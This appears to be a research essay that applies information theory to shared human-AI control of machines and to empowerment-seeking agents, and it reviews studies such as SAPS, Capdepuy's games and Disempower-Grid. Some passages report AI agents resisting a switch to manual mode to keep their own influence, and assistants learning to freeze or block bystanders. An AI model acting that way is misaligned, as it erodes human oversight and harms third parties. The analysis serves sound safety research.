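When an AI joins a machine that a person already operates, designers often can't add an axis, so they have to divide the existing controls. In *blending*, the machine executes a weighted average of the two commands. In a *handover*, one party at a time has full control. In *split control*, each party permanently controls some of the axes. The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* places continuous blending at the most fluid end of the range. It also describes "co-activity", in which the human and the robot often do independent tasks in the same environment.

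The usual formula for blending has a coefficient α, the weight of the AI's command. With noise added it becomes

R = (1 − α)A + αB + noise

Suppose each party's power is 15 and the noise power is 1. At α = 0, the person has sole control and their limit is 2 bits. At α = 0.5, the person's signal arrives with a quarter of its power, so their limit falls to ½ log₂(1 + 3.75), or about 1.12 bits, if the AI's input is known, and to about 0.42 bits if it isn't. The limit on the sum of the two parties' rates is 1.54 bits.

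So an even blend carries less in total than either party could carry alone. Blending weakens both signals and leaves the noise as strong as before. If the person and the AI instead took turns, with full control for half the time each, they would have 1 bit each and 2 in total. Turn-taking can match or beat any fixed blend in this example, because the limit on a blend's sum,

½ log₂(1 + 15[(1 − α)² + α²])

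is below 2 bits for every α between 0 and 1, whereas turns always give 2, however the parties divide the time.

This ranking depends on where the noise comes from. If the noise is a tremor in the person's hand, blending weakens the tremor along with the signal, and a person who knows the AI's input keeps their 2 bits. Designers usually blend so that the AI can correct the person's errors, and a correction can improve the outcome while reducing the person's influence.

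Comparing split control with the other two methods requires at least two axes, so the next table covers a two-axis arm. As before, each party has power 15 and each axis has noise 1.

| Method | Person's limit, AI's input known | Person's rate, AI's input unknown | Limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Even blend on both axes | 2.25 | 0.84 | 3.09 |
| Handover, half the time each | 2 | 2 | 4 |
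| Split, one axis each | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The handover figures assume that both parties know whose turn it is. Under that assumption, handover and split control are equal in bits, but handover lets the person move the arm anywhere half of the time, while split control gives them constant control of only one axis.

Some designers guarantee the person a minimum weight. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), α rises with the robot's confidence about what the user wants, but never above 0.8, so that the user always has some control. That still leaves the person little influence in the lever model, where at α = 0.8 they would have 0.34 of their original 2 bits, or 0.04 if they didn't know the AI's input. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) observes that users often lose control authority when a robot predicts their intent with high confidence, and reports a preliminary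 study with 16 people in which a different method left them more of it.

### Evidence from shared-control machines

None of the experiments below measured both parties' influence in bits, so they test the model only indirectly.

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of blending and handover. Fourteen people used a gamepad to help a pretrained AI policy control a robot arm. In simulation, they put cups on plates and objects into drawers. Thirteen of them also worked with a real arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. Each person tried each task three times with each method.

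The handover method, called takeover, gave the person full control whenever they moved the joystick and returned it to the AI when they stopped. The fixed blend used α = 0.5 while the person was giving commands. A third method set α by how closely the two commands agreed in direction, giving almost all the weight to the AI's command when they pointed the same way and to the person's when they were opposed.

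| Method | Success in simulation | Time under human control | Success on the real arm | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 100% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Fixed blend | 44.0% | 46.5% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Agreement-weighted blend | 75.0% | 42.9% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 32.2% | 77.4% | 44.3% |

In simulation the fixed blend was no more successful than the person alone, and it didn't reduce their workload. Zhou and colleagues think the likely reason is that one of the tasks required a long movement directly against the AI's. If each command can range from −1 to 1 and the AI pushes at −1, an even blend of the two can only range from −1 to 0. The person can slow or stop the arm but can't reverse it. As with the cursor that the AI always pushes left, they have influence but can't get the result they want.

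On the real arm, the fixed blend did nearly as well as the agreement-weighted one, so the study doesn't show that blending is generally worse. Time under human control doesn't measure influence. It was almost the same for all three methods on the real arm, while success ranged from 64% to 77%.

The design also shows how easily containment fails. Leaving the joystick alone kept the arm still before the AI joined, but now it lets the AI move the arm. To hold the arm nearly still under takeover, the user has to keep giving a command just above the software's detection threshold. Once the user opens or closes the gripper, however, the AI can't reverse that for a while. Zhou and colleagues added this single-axis handover to give users more control over grasping and to prevent accidental drops.

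*BlenDAgger* (2026), which uses blended control to collect corrections for training a robot, measures the time from the start of an intervention until the robot's movement is within 20% of the direction and speed that the user commands. In a simulated coffee-making task, a fixed blend of α = 0.5 and several adaptive ones trained robots about equally well, but the adaptive features returned some control to the user sooner. Two systems with similar final performance can therefore differ in how much influence the user has when intervening.

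In shared steering, a driver and an automatic system both apply torque to one wheel. Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, designed a system that lets the driver intervene without switching the automation off. *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness* proposes an index of cooperation that multiplies the two torques at each moment and sums the products over a period. The index rises when both torques act in the same direction and falls when they oppose each other. It detects correlated actions but, like matching selections on the drug pump, can't show who is following whom.

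*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) came closest to measuring a person's influence in bits. It used recordings of over 540,000 time steps from earlier experiments in which people typed by eye gaze, operated a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. For each interface, it estimated the mutual information between the user's command and the change of state that followed. In four of the five datasets, higher estimates correlated with better task performance.

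One Lunar Lander assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. The commands therefore carried little information about the very next state, and higher scores on this measure went with worse play. When Reddy and colleagues instead measured information about the state at the end of the game, up to 1,000 steps later, higher scores went with better play. They concluded that the assistant reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over later ones, because a player who has crashed can't influence anything. If so, an added device can shrink the region for a single step and still enlarge what the person can do over a whole game.

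The evidence for that is only suggestive. The score came from recordings, not interventions. It also counts how well the current state predicts the player's command, so it can rise without any gain in influence. Reddy and colleagues didn't measure the assistant's influence, so we can't compute a region from their data either.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built a version of the same game in which one partner turns the main engine on or off and the other fires the left thruster, the right thruster or neither. They split control to keep the human from taking over the task and the AI from becoming only a safety net. If each frame of the game shows which thrusters fired, the partners can send 1 and 1.58 bits per frame, respectively, without interfering with each other. But when the craft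 is tilted, the main engine also pushes it sideways, so what one partner can achieve soon depends on how the other has tilted the craft.

So far, Simmons and colleagues have tested their AI agents only with artificial partners, and a study with 100 people is still to come. Some of the artificial partners had human-like delays and limits on perception. An agent trained with such partners averaged 203 points with new partners of that kind and 267 with other kinds. Results varied far more among the human-like partners than within any other group. All the partners had the same thrusters, so the differences came from how the partners used them.

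People probably use only a small part of the capacity of such controls. The game runs at 50 frames per second, which gives the side thrusters a nominal capacity of about 79 bits per second. In an informal pilot, twenty people playing alone pressed them about once a second.

People are also poor judges of how much influence they have left. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked 60 people to keep a cursor on a moving target with a joystick. Unknown to them, a computer removed a set percentage of the distance between the cursor and the target. After each trial, people rated how much control they felt they had.

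Participants felt more in control with a 33% correction than with none. Their ratings at 80%, 85% and 90% didn't differ reliably from those without help, and they felt less in control only at 95% and above. At 90%, a joystick error that would have moved the cursor 100 pixels off target moved it only 10. This is a blend with α = 0.9 in which the AI always aims at the target. At that setting, the person in the noisy lever example would keep about 0.10 bits of their original 2. A screen adds much less noise than the lever, so the real loss was probably smaller in proportion, but a tenfold reduction still leaves a person with about a tenth as many distinguishable cursor positions. A user's feeling of control is therefore weak evidence that an added device has left their influence intact.

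### More options and less influence

A larger region means that more outcomes are possible, but it doesn't determine which one the person will get. The containment rule assumes that both parties can ignore the new settings, but the person can't make the AI ignore settings that belong to it.

Even two parties who each want as much influence as possible can end up worse off with more options. Suppose a person and an AI share a two-axis arm, each with power 15 to spend and noise 1 on each axis, and each treats the other's force as noise. If each has to put all its force on one axis, they will settle on different axes, because either can escape a shared axis by switching. Each then has 2 bits of influence. Now suppose each may divide its force between the axes. They could still use separate axes, but if both spread their force evenly, each has only 0.91 bits, and neither can improve by changing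 alone. The total may therefore fall from 4 bits to 1.83, even though the region of achievable rates is larger.

*Equilibria of Channel Selection Games in Parallel Multiple Access Channels* (Perlaza, Lasaulce and Debbah, 2011) proves a related result for two radio transmitters that share two channels of unequal quality. When signals are strong, transmitters that may use both channels settle on a total data rate no higher than the best they could settle on if each had to pick one. The paper compares this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down. *On the Nash Equilibria in Decentralized Parallel Interference Channels* (2011) reports the same effect in simulations where each transmitter has its own receiver.

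The person can lose even more if the AI isn't trying to preserve anyone's influence. If an engineer gives the AI a veto over an arm that the person had steered alone, the region grows, but the person's guaranteed influence falls from 1 bit to zero. As long as the old settings keep their effects, adding settings for the AI cannot raise the person's guaranteed influence, and adding settings for the person cannot lower it.

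## What happens when each agent seeks its own influence over time?

In the one-step model, the environment always starts in the same state, so nothing an agent does affects what it can do next. Over a longer task, actions can change the environment's state, and an agent has more influence in some states than in others. For example, a person alone on a row of three tiles can step left, step right or stay. On the middle tile, the three actions have different results, so the person has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of influence. On an end tile, a wall gives two of the actions the same result, which leaves 1 bit.

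Each state is therefore a channel of its own, and the person's average influence is

Σ p(r) C(r), summed over r

where p(r) is the share of time the person spends in state r and C(r) is the capacity of their channel in that state. This assumes they know which state they are in. Capdepuy, whose example this is, shows that someone who is equally likely to be at either end has only 0.58 bits. Stepping left twice would solve the problem, because the person would then be at the left end for certain and have 1 bit again.

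If an AI shares the environment, its policy affects the sum through both how much time the person spends in each state and how noisy the person's channel is there. The person's own policy affects only the time spent in each state, because capacity already assumes the best use of each channel. So two agents that both seek influence may compete over which state they are in, or help each other reach a good one.

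### What earlier results add

Over many steps, both parties can also use feedback from earlier results. This can enlarge the capacity region when there are two senders, as Gaarder and Wolf showed in 1975 for the adder channel, which models the shared cursor. With a single sender and a memoryless channel, feedback can simplify the code but can't raise the capacity.

*A New Achievable Rate Region for the Discrete Memoryless Multiple-Access Channel* (2009) describes their method as having two stages. Suppose the person and the AI each choose 1,000 pushes by tossing coins. The cursor stays put about 500 times, and only the person and the AI can tell who pushed which way, because each knows its own push. They share 500 bits that an observer lacks, so they can act as one sender and transmit those bits with all three cursor movements, at 1.58 bits per push. That takes about 315 more pushes. The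 observer receives 2,000 bits from about 1,315 pushes, or 1.52 bits per push, compared with at most 1.5 without feedback.

Better schemes do almost as well as full coordination. Tandon and Ulukus (2008), in *Outer Bounds for Multiple Access Channels with Feedback using Dependence Balance*, worked out the adder's full capacity region with feedback. By their formula, the largest total rate is about 1.582 bits, just below the joint capacity of 1.585. They also show that the region stays inside the bound for full cooperation at every point where feedback helps.

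*Distributed Joint Source-Channel Coding on a Multiple Access Channel with Side Information* (2008) explains that, for the lever that both parties push with varying force, feedback works as if the two forces could be correlated. But the more correlated the forces are, the less information each carries about its own sender. With power 3 each and noise 1, the best correlation is about 0.52, for a total of 1.67 bits. The total is 1.40 bits without feedback and 1.85 bits with full coordination.

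Feedback doesn't help with the staircase lamp. *New Bounds for the Capacity Region of the Finite-State Multiple Access Channel* (2008) proves this for XOR and similar channels, even when the noise has memory. The lamp's two states are already equally likely when the parties act independently, so cooperating doesn't improve anything. Feedback can help when the memory is elsewhere in the channel. *Capacity Region of the Finite-State Multiple Access Channel with and without Feedback* (2007) gives an example based on the "trapdoor" channel, a box that always holds one ball marked 0 or 1. The sender drops in another ball, and one of the two falls out at random. With feedback, this channel can carry about 0.69 bits per ball, and the senders who share it do better than they could without feedback.

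These findings assume that the senders and the observer both see every result. *Switched Feedback for the Multiple-Access Channel* (Kosut, Langberg and Effros, 2025) studies the case where each result goes either to the observer or back to the senders, never to both. On the adder, if no more than about 58% of the results reach the observer, the senders can still put the full 1.585 bits into each result that does. If the schedule is fixed in advance, it's best to have all the feedback first, so that the senders learn about each other's messages before they start to cooperate.

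Feedback also makes mutual information a poor measure of influence. Suppose a lamp goes on or off at random every second, and an AI presses one of two buttons to record what the lamp showed a second earlier. The buttons aren't connected to the lamp. Over 100 seconds, the record of presses and the record of the lamp share 99 bits, although the AI had no influence whatsoever. Directed information, which Massey introduced in 1990, avoids this mistake:

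I(Aⁿ → Rⁿ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Rᵢ | R₁…Rᵢ₋₁), summed over the steps i = 1 to n

At each step, directed information measures how much the actions so far tell us about the new result beyond what the earlier results already told us. For the button presses, this is always zero. Directed information doesn't remove the effect of a hidden common cause, though, so it would still be misleading when both the man and the AI can see the block on the table.

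Capdepuy uses directed information to extend empowerment to agents that react to results as they act. Kramer used directed information to describe the capacity region of any memoryless multiple-access channel with feedback, but Tandon and Ulukus note that nobody can compute the general expression. In experiments with two agents, Capdepuy avoids this difficulty by measuring influence one step at a time and letting the state change between steps.

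### Competing over the next state

The gains from feedback require both parties to follow an agreed code. In Capdepuy's experiments, each agent instead adopts whatever policy gives it the most influence. The first scenario is abstract, but one can picture a machine with manual and automatic modes. At every step, the person and the AI each choose 0 or 1. Their choices and the current mode determine the chance that the next mode is manual, and the next mode is all that either can influence.

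| Current mode | Person's choice | Chance of manual next if the AI chooses 0 | Chance of manual next if the AI chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| manual | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| manual | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| automatic | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| automatic | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In manual mode the person's choice matters much more than the AI's, and in automatic mode it's the other way round. Both see the current mode. Capdepuy calculated how much time each pair of policies on a grid would spend in each mode, then looked for Nash equilibria, which are pairs where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The only equilibrium gave each agent about 0.06 bits, although other policies would have given each about 0.15.

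The transition table shows how the rest was lost. At the equilibrium, the person always chooses 1 and the AI always chooses 0, each pushing towards its own mode, and the system spends half of the time in each. In manual mode, the person's two options lead to manual with probability 0.3 or 0.7, so the person's influence is 1 − h(0.3), or 0.119 bits. In automatic mode, the person's options lead to manual with probability 0.2 or 0.3, so their influence is only 0.010 bits. The average is 0.064 bits.

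If the AI chose 1 in manual mode, the person's options there would lead to manual mode with probability 0.2 or 0.8, which amounts to 0.278 bits. The AI yields when it makes this choice and resists when it makes its equilibrium choice. The person can likewise yield in automatic mode by choosing 0. The next table lists the person's influence first and the AI's second, calculated from the same probabilities.

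| | AI yields | AI resists |
|---|---|---|
| Person yields | 0.144, 0.144 | 0.053, 0.171 |
| Person resists | 0.171, 0.053 | 0.064, 0.064 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets more influence by resisting, whatever the other does, but when both resist, each ends up with less than half the influence it would have had if both had yielded.

Capdepuy calls the scenario close to a zero-sum game, since each agent tries to spend more time in its own mode at the other's expense. This is true of the time, but the agents' total influence isn't fixed. If both leave each other's channels as clear as possible, the total is 0.288 bits however they divide the time between the modes. At the equilibrium they divide the time equally, as they would if both yielded, but the total is only 0.128 bits because they make each other's channels noisier.

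### When both do better in the same state

In Capdepuy's second scenario, one state is good for both agents and the other is poor for both.

| A | B | Chance of the good state next, from good | Chance of the good state next, from poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The same search found four equilibria. Capdepuy describes the policies behind the best one, and the transition table is enough to identify the others.

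| In the good state | In the poor state | Time in the good state | Influence of each | Correlation, I(A;B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both choose 0 | both choose 1 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| both choose 0 | both choose 0 | 71% | 0.44 | 0 |
| both choose 1 | both choose 1 | 62% | 0.23 | 0 |
| both choose 1 | both choose 0 | 50% | 0.16 | 1 |

The two agents have identical interests here, but they can still get stuck with a third of the influence they could have. In the worst equilibrium, if one agent switches to 0 in the good state while the other keeps choosing 1, both go straight to the poor state, so they would have to switch together to do better.

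The last column shows a lot of correlated behaviour in both the best and the worst equilibrium, so it is hard to conclude much from the correlation. It arises because both agents see the state and respond to it, and Capdepuy points out that it depends on how the actions are labelled. If choosing 1 were the best way both to reach the good state and to stay in it, the best policies would show no correlation.

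In a third scenario, agents can explicitly help each other. Two agents climb a mountain with levels from 0 to 5. Each can stay, climb one level, climb down one to five levels, or help the other up. An agent has the most influence at the top because it can go down to any level from there. Climbing alone succeeds 10% of the time and ends in a one-level fall 30% of the time, so an agent on its own tends to lose height. With help, the chance of success rises to 70%. An agent can help only from just above the other, so the two climb fastest by taking turns climbing and helping.

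There are too many policies to check them all, so Capdepuy used simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones to keep. One version changed each agent's policy in turn to raise that agent's own influence. The other changed both policies at once to raise the sum of the two agents' influence.

| Policies | Influence of each | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
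| Random | 0.05 | not given |
| Selfish search, one typical result | 0.66 | 0 |
| Selfish search, another typical result | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| Joint search, most runs | 1.55 | 1.38 |

The selfish search kept cycling between solutions and never settled, so its two figures are snapshots, not equilibria. Capdepuy suggests that measuring influence over a single step may be too short-term to reveal the value of helping, but also says the search method may be at fault. The first suggestion seems doubtful, because the score averages influence over the long run, so it already rewards an agent for reaching the top later. A simpler explanation is that an agent that starts to help gains little until its partner helps in return, which is the same trap as in the second scenario.

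Based on these cases, Capdepuy advises designers to make the states that are good for one agent good for the others too, as far as they can. Where agents have to compete, Capdepuy recommends that each maximise a combination of its own influence and that of the others. The three scenarios are small and their transition probabilities are invented, so they show that selfish policies can waste influence, but not how often this happens.

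### One output each

In all three scenarios, both agents observe the same state and count any effect on it as influence. In the mountain scenario, even moving the other climber counts. Shah and colleagues wanted each agent to care only about its own future, and so gave each its own output. Let X_A be the person's own state some steps from now and X_B the AI's, and let A and B be their whole sequences of actions until then. For small actions,

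- X_A ≈ F_AA·A + F_AB·B + noise
- X_B ≈ F_BA·A + F_BB·B + noise

The matrices F describe how sensitive each state is to each agent's actions. Shah and colleagues get them by linearising the system. They calculate how it would move if nobody acted, and then how a small push at each moment would change the outcome. F_AA carries the person's signal, and F_AB carries the AI's interference, which counts as additional noise in the person's channel.

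Each agent must then divide its limited power among the directions in which it can push. The best way is called water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel whose floor is higher where there is more noise, so that more water collects where there is less. Suppose an agent has power 4 and can push in two directions with noise 1 and 3. The water level is 4, so it puts power 3 into the first direction and 1 into the second, for a total influence of 1.21 bits. If the other agent adds 3 units of noise to the first direction, the floor there rises to 4 and the water level to 5.5. The first agent's best response is to put 1.5 into the first direction and 2.5 into the second, and its influence falls to 0.67 bits.

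That response changes the noise for the other agent, which has to recalculate too. If the agents keep recalculating until neither changes its response, they have reached a Nash equilibrium. Under certain conditions, they reach the same one from any starting point. On the two-axis arm, the agents were at a Nash equilibrium when both spread their force evenly and got 0.91 bits each.

The equilibrium gives each agent's empowerment in the current state but doesn't determine how the agent moves. Shah and colleagues use a simpler rule to choose moves. An "egoistic" agent takes the action that most increases its own empowerment, assuming the others do nothing. An "altruistic" agent does the same for the empowerment of another agent that the designer has chosen. So, unlike Capdepuy's equilibrium policies, the moves in their simulations are not necessarily best responses to one another.

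### Linked pendulums and a flock

Shah and colleagues first tested two side-by-side pendulums with their tips joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent can turn only its own hinge, and its empowerment measures how much it can affect its own angle 1.3 seconds later. The upright position is attractive because it is unstable, so a small push there has a large effect later. They varied the maximum torque available to each agent and recorded which pendulums got within 1 radian of upright.

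If one egoistic agent was much stronger, it usually reached the top and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. If the two had similar torque, both could reach the top together. Each then had a good deal of influence, but generally less than a dominant agent had alone at the top. With a maximum torque below about 0.5, neither reached the top.

In the second version, the right-hand agent worked to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment, while the left-hand agent remained egoistic. The left pendulum reached the top over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it couldn't rise when both agents were egoistic. Giving the right-hand agent more torque widened the range further. Changing only the right-hand agent's objective meant that its strength helped a weaker partner rise instead of holding it down. This is encouraging for people working with stronger machines,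 though a pendulum's angle is very different from what people want from an assistant.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that each controlled their own turning. Under the usual flocking rule, which makes neighbours align, the flock converged on one direction and the agents' average empowerment fell. When each agent also maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a version with 100 agents, 99 worked to empower a single leader. The leader ended up moving against the rest, who aligned with one another and gave up much of their own freedom to choose a direction.

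Small modelling choices can greatly change the results of such simulations. Shah and colleagues compare their flock with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner. The agents in that model had a seemingly similar aim, to maximise the number of different views they could reach, but they stayed together and moved in the same direction.

### Which model fits which case

The choice of channel depends on whose future state matters to whom.

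| Situation | What counts as influence | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| A person and an AI steer one robotic arm | effects on the arm, for both | multiple-access channel |
| A worker and a mobile robot share a warehouse aisle | effects on one's own position | interference channel |
| An assistant tries to widen a person's options | the person's effects only | the person's channel, with the AI as part of the environment |
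| A person and a chatbot answer each other | effects on the other's next message | directed information in both directions |

If actions also change what the parties can do later, any of these models needs a state with memory.

The first two models can give very different impressions of the same AI. With the stronger AI motor on the shared lever, the person had only 0.12 bits when the AI's force was treated as noise, as in an interference channel, but a full bit when that force was known. Treating the AI as noise is reasonable for a worker who can't predict it, but would exaggerate the harm to someone who can.

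None of these simulations shows that trained AI systems seek influence. Capdepuy, and Shah and colleagues, built their agents to maximise empowerment, whereas developers generally train AI systems on other objectives. For living things, Salge and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment, from a strong one, that they actually calculate it. They don't put forward the strong version for biology, and consider neither settled. Applying even the weak version to a trained AI system would require evidence from that system's behaviour.

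The simulations offer predictions for any system that seeks its own influence, whatever the reason. Capdepuy's first scenario is the most worrying, since neither agent has any interest in harming the other. An AI would start the same dynamic if it resisted a switch to manual mode merely because it could do more in automatic mode. If the person also cares only about influence, their best response is to resist as well. But Capdepuy's agents know the transition probabilities exactly and care only about influence, whereas a person might gladly leave a machine in automatic mode if it was doing what they wanted.

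### Influence on the other, and influence from the other

So far, influence has meant effects on a shared environment or on an agent's own state, but a person and an AI can also influence each other. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent and its environment as two parties that take turns sending each other symbols. The agent sends actions and receives observations. Its empowerment is the directed information from its actions to its observations. Its plasticity is the directed information from its observations to its actions, which measures how much its observations shape its actions. To measure both over any stretch of time, the paper generalises directed information to sequences that can start late or differ in length.

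The environment receives what the agent sends and sends what the agent receives so, by definition, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, each of whom is the other's environment. The more chips one player has, the more bets that player can make, and the more the other player's behaviour can depend on those bets.

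For a person and an AI that only exchange messages, the person's influence on the AI therefore equals the AI's plasticity. If the AI ignores what the person writes, both are zero, however many different messages the person could send.

The second main result limits the sum of the two. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the directed information in the two directions adds up to the ordinary mutual information:

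I(Aⁿ;Oⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) + I(Oⁿ⁻¹ → Aⁿ)

The second term stops at n − 1 because the last observation comes too late to affect any action. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, so over n exchanges, an agent's empowerment and plasticity together can't exceed n times log₂ of the number of possible actions or observations, whichever is smaller. If a person and an AI can each only answer yes or no, ten exchanges allow at most 10 bits of influence in both directions combined, so if one of them uses all 10, the other has none.

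Abel and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so a mouse there can learn the most from its surroundings. At the other end, the mouse fully controls the light and learns nothing new from it. The rooms in between mix the two. The limit applies only to learning and control over the same stretch of time, so an agent can alternate between them.

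A person doesn't necessarily lose influence over an AI as the AI gains influence over them, because the limit is usually far away. If each message is one of 10,000 words, ten exchanges allow about 133 bits, and influence in both directions can grow a great deal before reaching that. The limit forces a trade-off only once it is reached, as with the limit on the sum of the rates on the shared cursor.

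The measure also misses some kinds of influence. If the AI's replies are fully determined by its past interaction with the person, the directed information from the AI to the person is zero, even if the person does whatever the replies suggest. Abel and colleagues accept this consequence because a deterministic environment couldn't have behaved otherwise, so the agent's actions have nothing to vary with. They suggest measuring the effect on the agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions, because an agent that forgets part of the past may find even a deterministic environment unpredictable. Another option would be to vary the AI's rules and measure how much the person's actions change, which is closer to what people usually mean when they worry about an AI's influence on them.

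## What do tests of AI assistants show about who gains and who loses influence?

Most agents in those simulations sought influence for themselves, but a developer can instead train an AI to increase a person's influence. Such an AI doesn't need to know what the person wants. In an example from *AvE*, heavy objects block someone's way down a hallway. A robot could carry the person to where it thinks they are going, or it could clear the hallway. Clearing the hallway helps even if the robot doesn't know where they are going.

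This assistant chooses its policy p(b) so that the person's channel, p(r|a), carries as much information as possible, rather than competing to put its own information into the result. In the staircase example, it would leave its switch alone. If it had a veto, it would never use it. Over a longer task, it can also move the environment into a state where the person has a better channel.

### From game characters to coding assistants

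*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes coupled empowerment maximisation, a rule for computer-controlled characters in video games. The character picks the action with the highest weighted sum of three quantities: its own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and its potential influence on what the player perceives. The third quantity keeps the character close enough to affect the player. In earlier work, the character maximised the player's empowerment and behaved like a companion. The 2018 paper gives the player's empowerment a weight of −0.5, which makes the character an adversary.

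*AvE* applied the idea to assisting real people in 2020. Its first test used a simulated person in the middle of a grid, boxed in by four blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal from two candidates always succeeded when one of them was right, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When neither was right, it succeeded only 55% of the time. Sometimes it put a block on the true goal, and the person waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

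Twenty people then played Lunar Lander with an AI co-pilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the co-pilot's training included a bonus for empowerment, and 17% of the time when it didn't. Players' comments suggest that the bonus made the lander more stable but gave them less control over the side thrusters. When the bonus was too large, the co-pilot overrode the player and hovered. The bonus measured how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random simulated flights, a shortcut that saved computing time. This measure doesn't separate the player's influence from the co-pilot's, so the higher success rate is only indirect evidence that the player gained influence.

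*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) used effective empowerment instead. The system learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's current action, and the assistant is rewarded when knowing the action improves the prediction. The researchers tested it with a simulated cook in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used *AvE*'s method.

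Some of the same researchers applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) reasoned that each keystroke in routine code is easy to predict and so carries little information about the finished program. They trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Each training suggestion ended before its estimated probability fell below a threshold. In the version that people tried, the threshold was 1/16, so each training suggestion covered at most 4 bits of the programmer's choices.

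Of 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained version of the same model that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the untrained version, and deleted less of the code they had accepted. But the study didn't measure the programmers' influence, and users' approval is poor evidence of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential to disempower them. This suggests that people may like an assistant that leaves them with less control, although the study didn't measure disempowerment in bits.

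Heitzig and Potham also want AI to preserve people's power, but they measure power by the range of goals a person could attain.

### A bystander in the same room

In the flock that Shah and colleagues simulated, the leader gained influence because the helpers gave up their own freedom to choose a direction. When the helper is an AI assistant, other people may lose influence instead. Myers and colleagues assumed that only one person was present and warned that developers would have to consider whom to empower.

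Suppose a user and a bystander share a space with the user's assistant. Let A₁ be the user's action, A₂ the bystander's and B the assistant's. The assistant's policy p(b) then affects two channels:

- the user's: p(r|a₁) = Σ p(a₂) p(b) p(r|a₁,a₂,b), summed over a₂ and b
- the bystander's: p(r|a₂) = Σ p(a₁) p(b) p(r|a₁,a₂,b), summed over a₁ and b

Training the assistant only on the user's channel gives no weight to the bystander's. Suppose a box blocks the door of the user's room. A person whose door is clear can stay or leave, which gives them 1 bit. The assistant can push the box in front of the bystander's door or into an empty alcove. The user gains 1 bit either way, so the training objective doesn't favour the alcove, even though blocking the other door takes away the bystander's only bit. Without the alcove, the assistant could free the user only by shutting in the bystander.

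### The Disempower-Grid experiments

Yang and colleagues built a set of small grid worlds called Disempower-Grid to find out how often assistants harm bystanders in this way. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal square, earn a point, and get a new goal elsewhere. An assistant tries to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing either person's goal. In some conditions the assistant has a body and can push, or push and pull, the boxes next to it. In others it has no body and can move any box, and in one of these it can also freeze the bystander.

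By the earlier definition, any drop in the bystander's effective empowerment, compared with the reference assistant, counts as disempowerment. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens if the assistant makes enough local trade-offs. A local trade-off is an action that, compared with what the reference assistant would do, raises the user's expected future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Suppose the trained assistant makes η extra local trade-offs, with later ones counting slightly less, and the bystander gains at most ε from everything else it does differently. The bystander is worse off if ηδ > ε. For example, if η is 10, δ is 0.3 bits and ε is 2 bits, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall.

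This says little more than that the bystander loses if the losses exceed the gains. The theorem also measures the loss from each action over the rest of the episode, so one later loss can count against several of the actions that led to it. ε has to be large enough to make up for that double counting.

The theorem also does not require the bystander's loss to be necessary for the user's gain. Pushing the box in front of the bystander's door can count as a local trade-off even if there is an empty alcove beside it, because the comparison is with the reference assistant, not the best alternative.

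In the current version of the paper, trained assistants disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the condition. The rate was highest for assistants that inferred the user's goal and lowest for those that maximised the user's empowerment, even though the assistant with the lowest rate could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't consistently make disempowerment more common.

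Limiting what an assistant can do doesn't necessarily protect bystanders. In one example from an earlier version of the paper, an assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but disempowered the bystander about as much. In another, an assistant trained only to maximise the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on.

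### What the percentages measure

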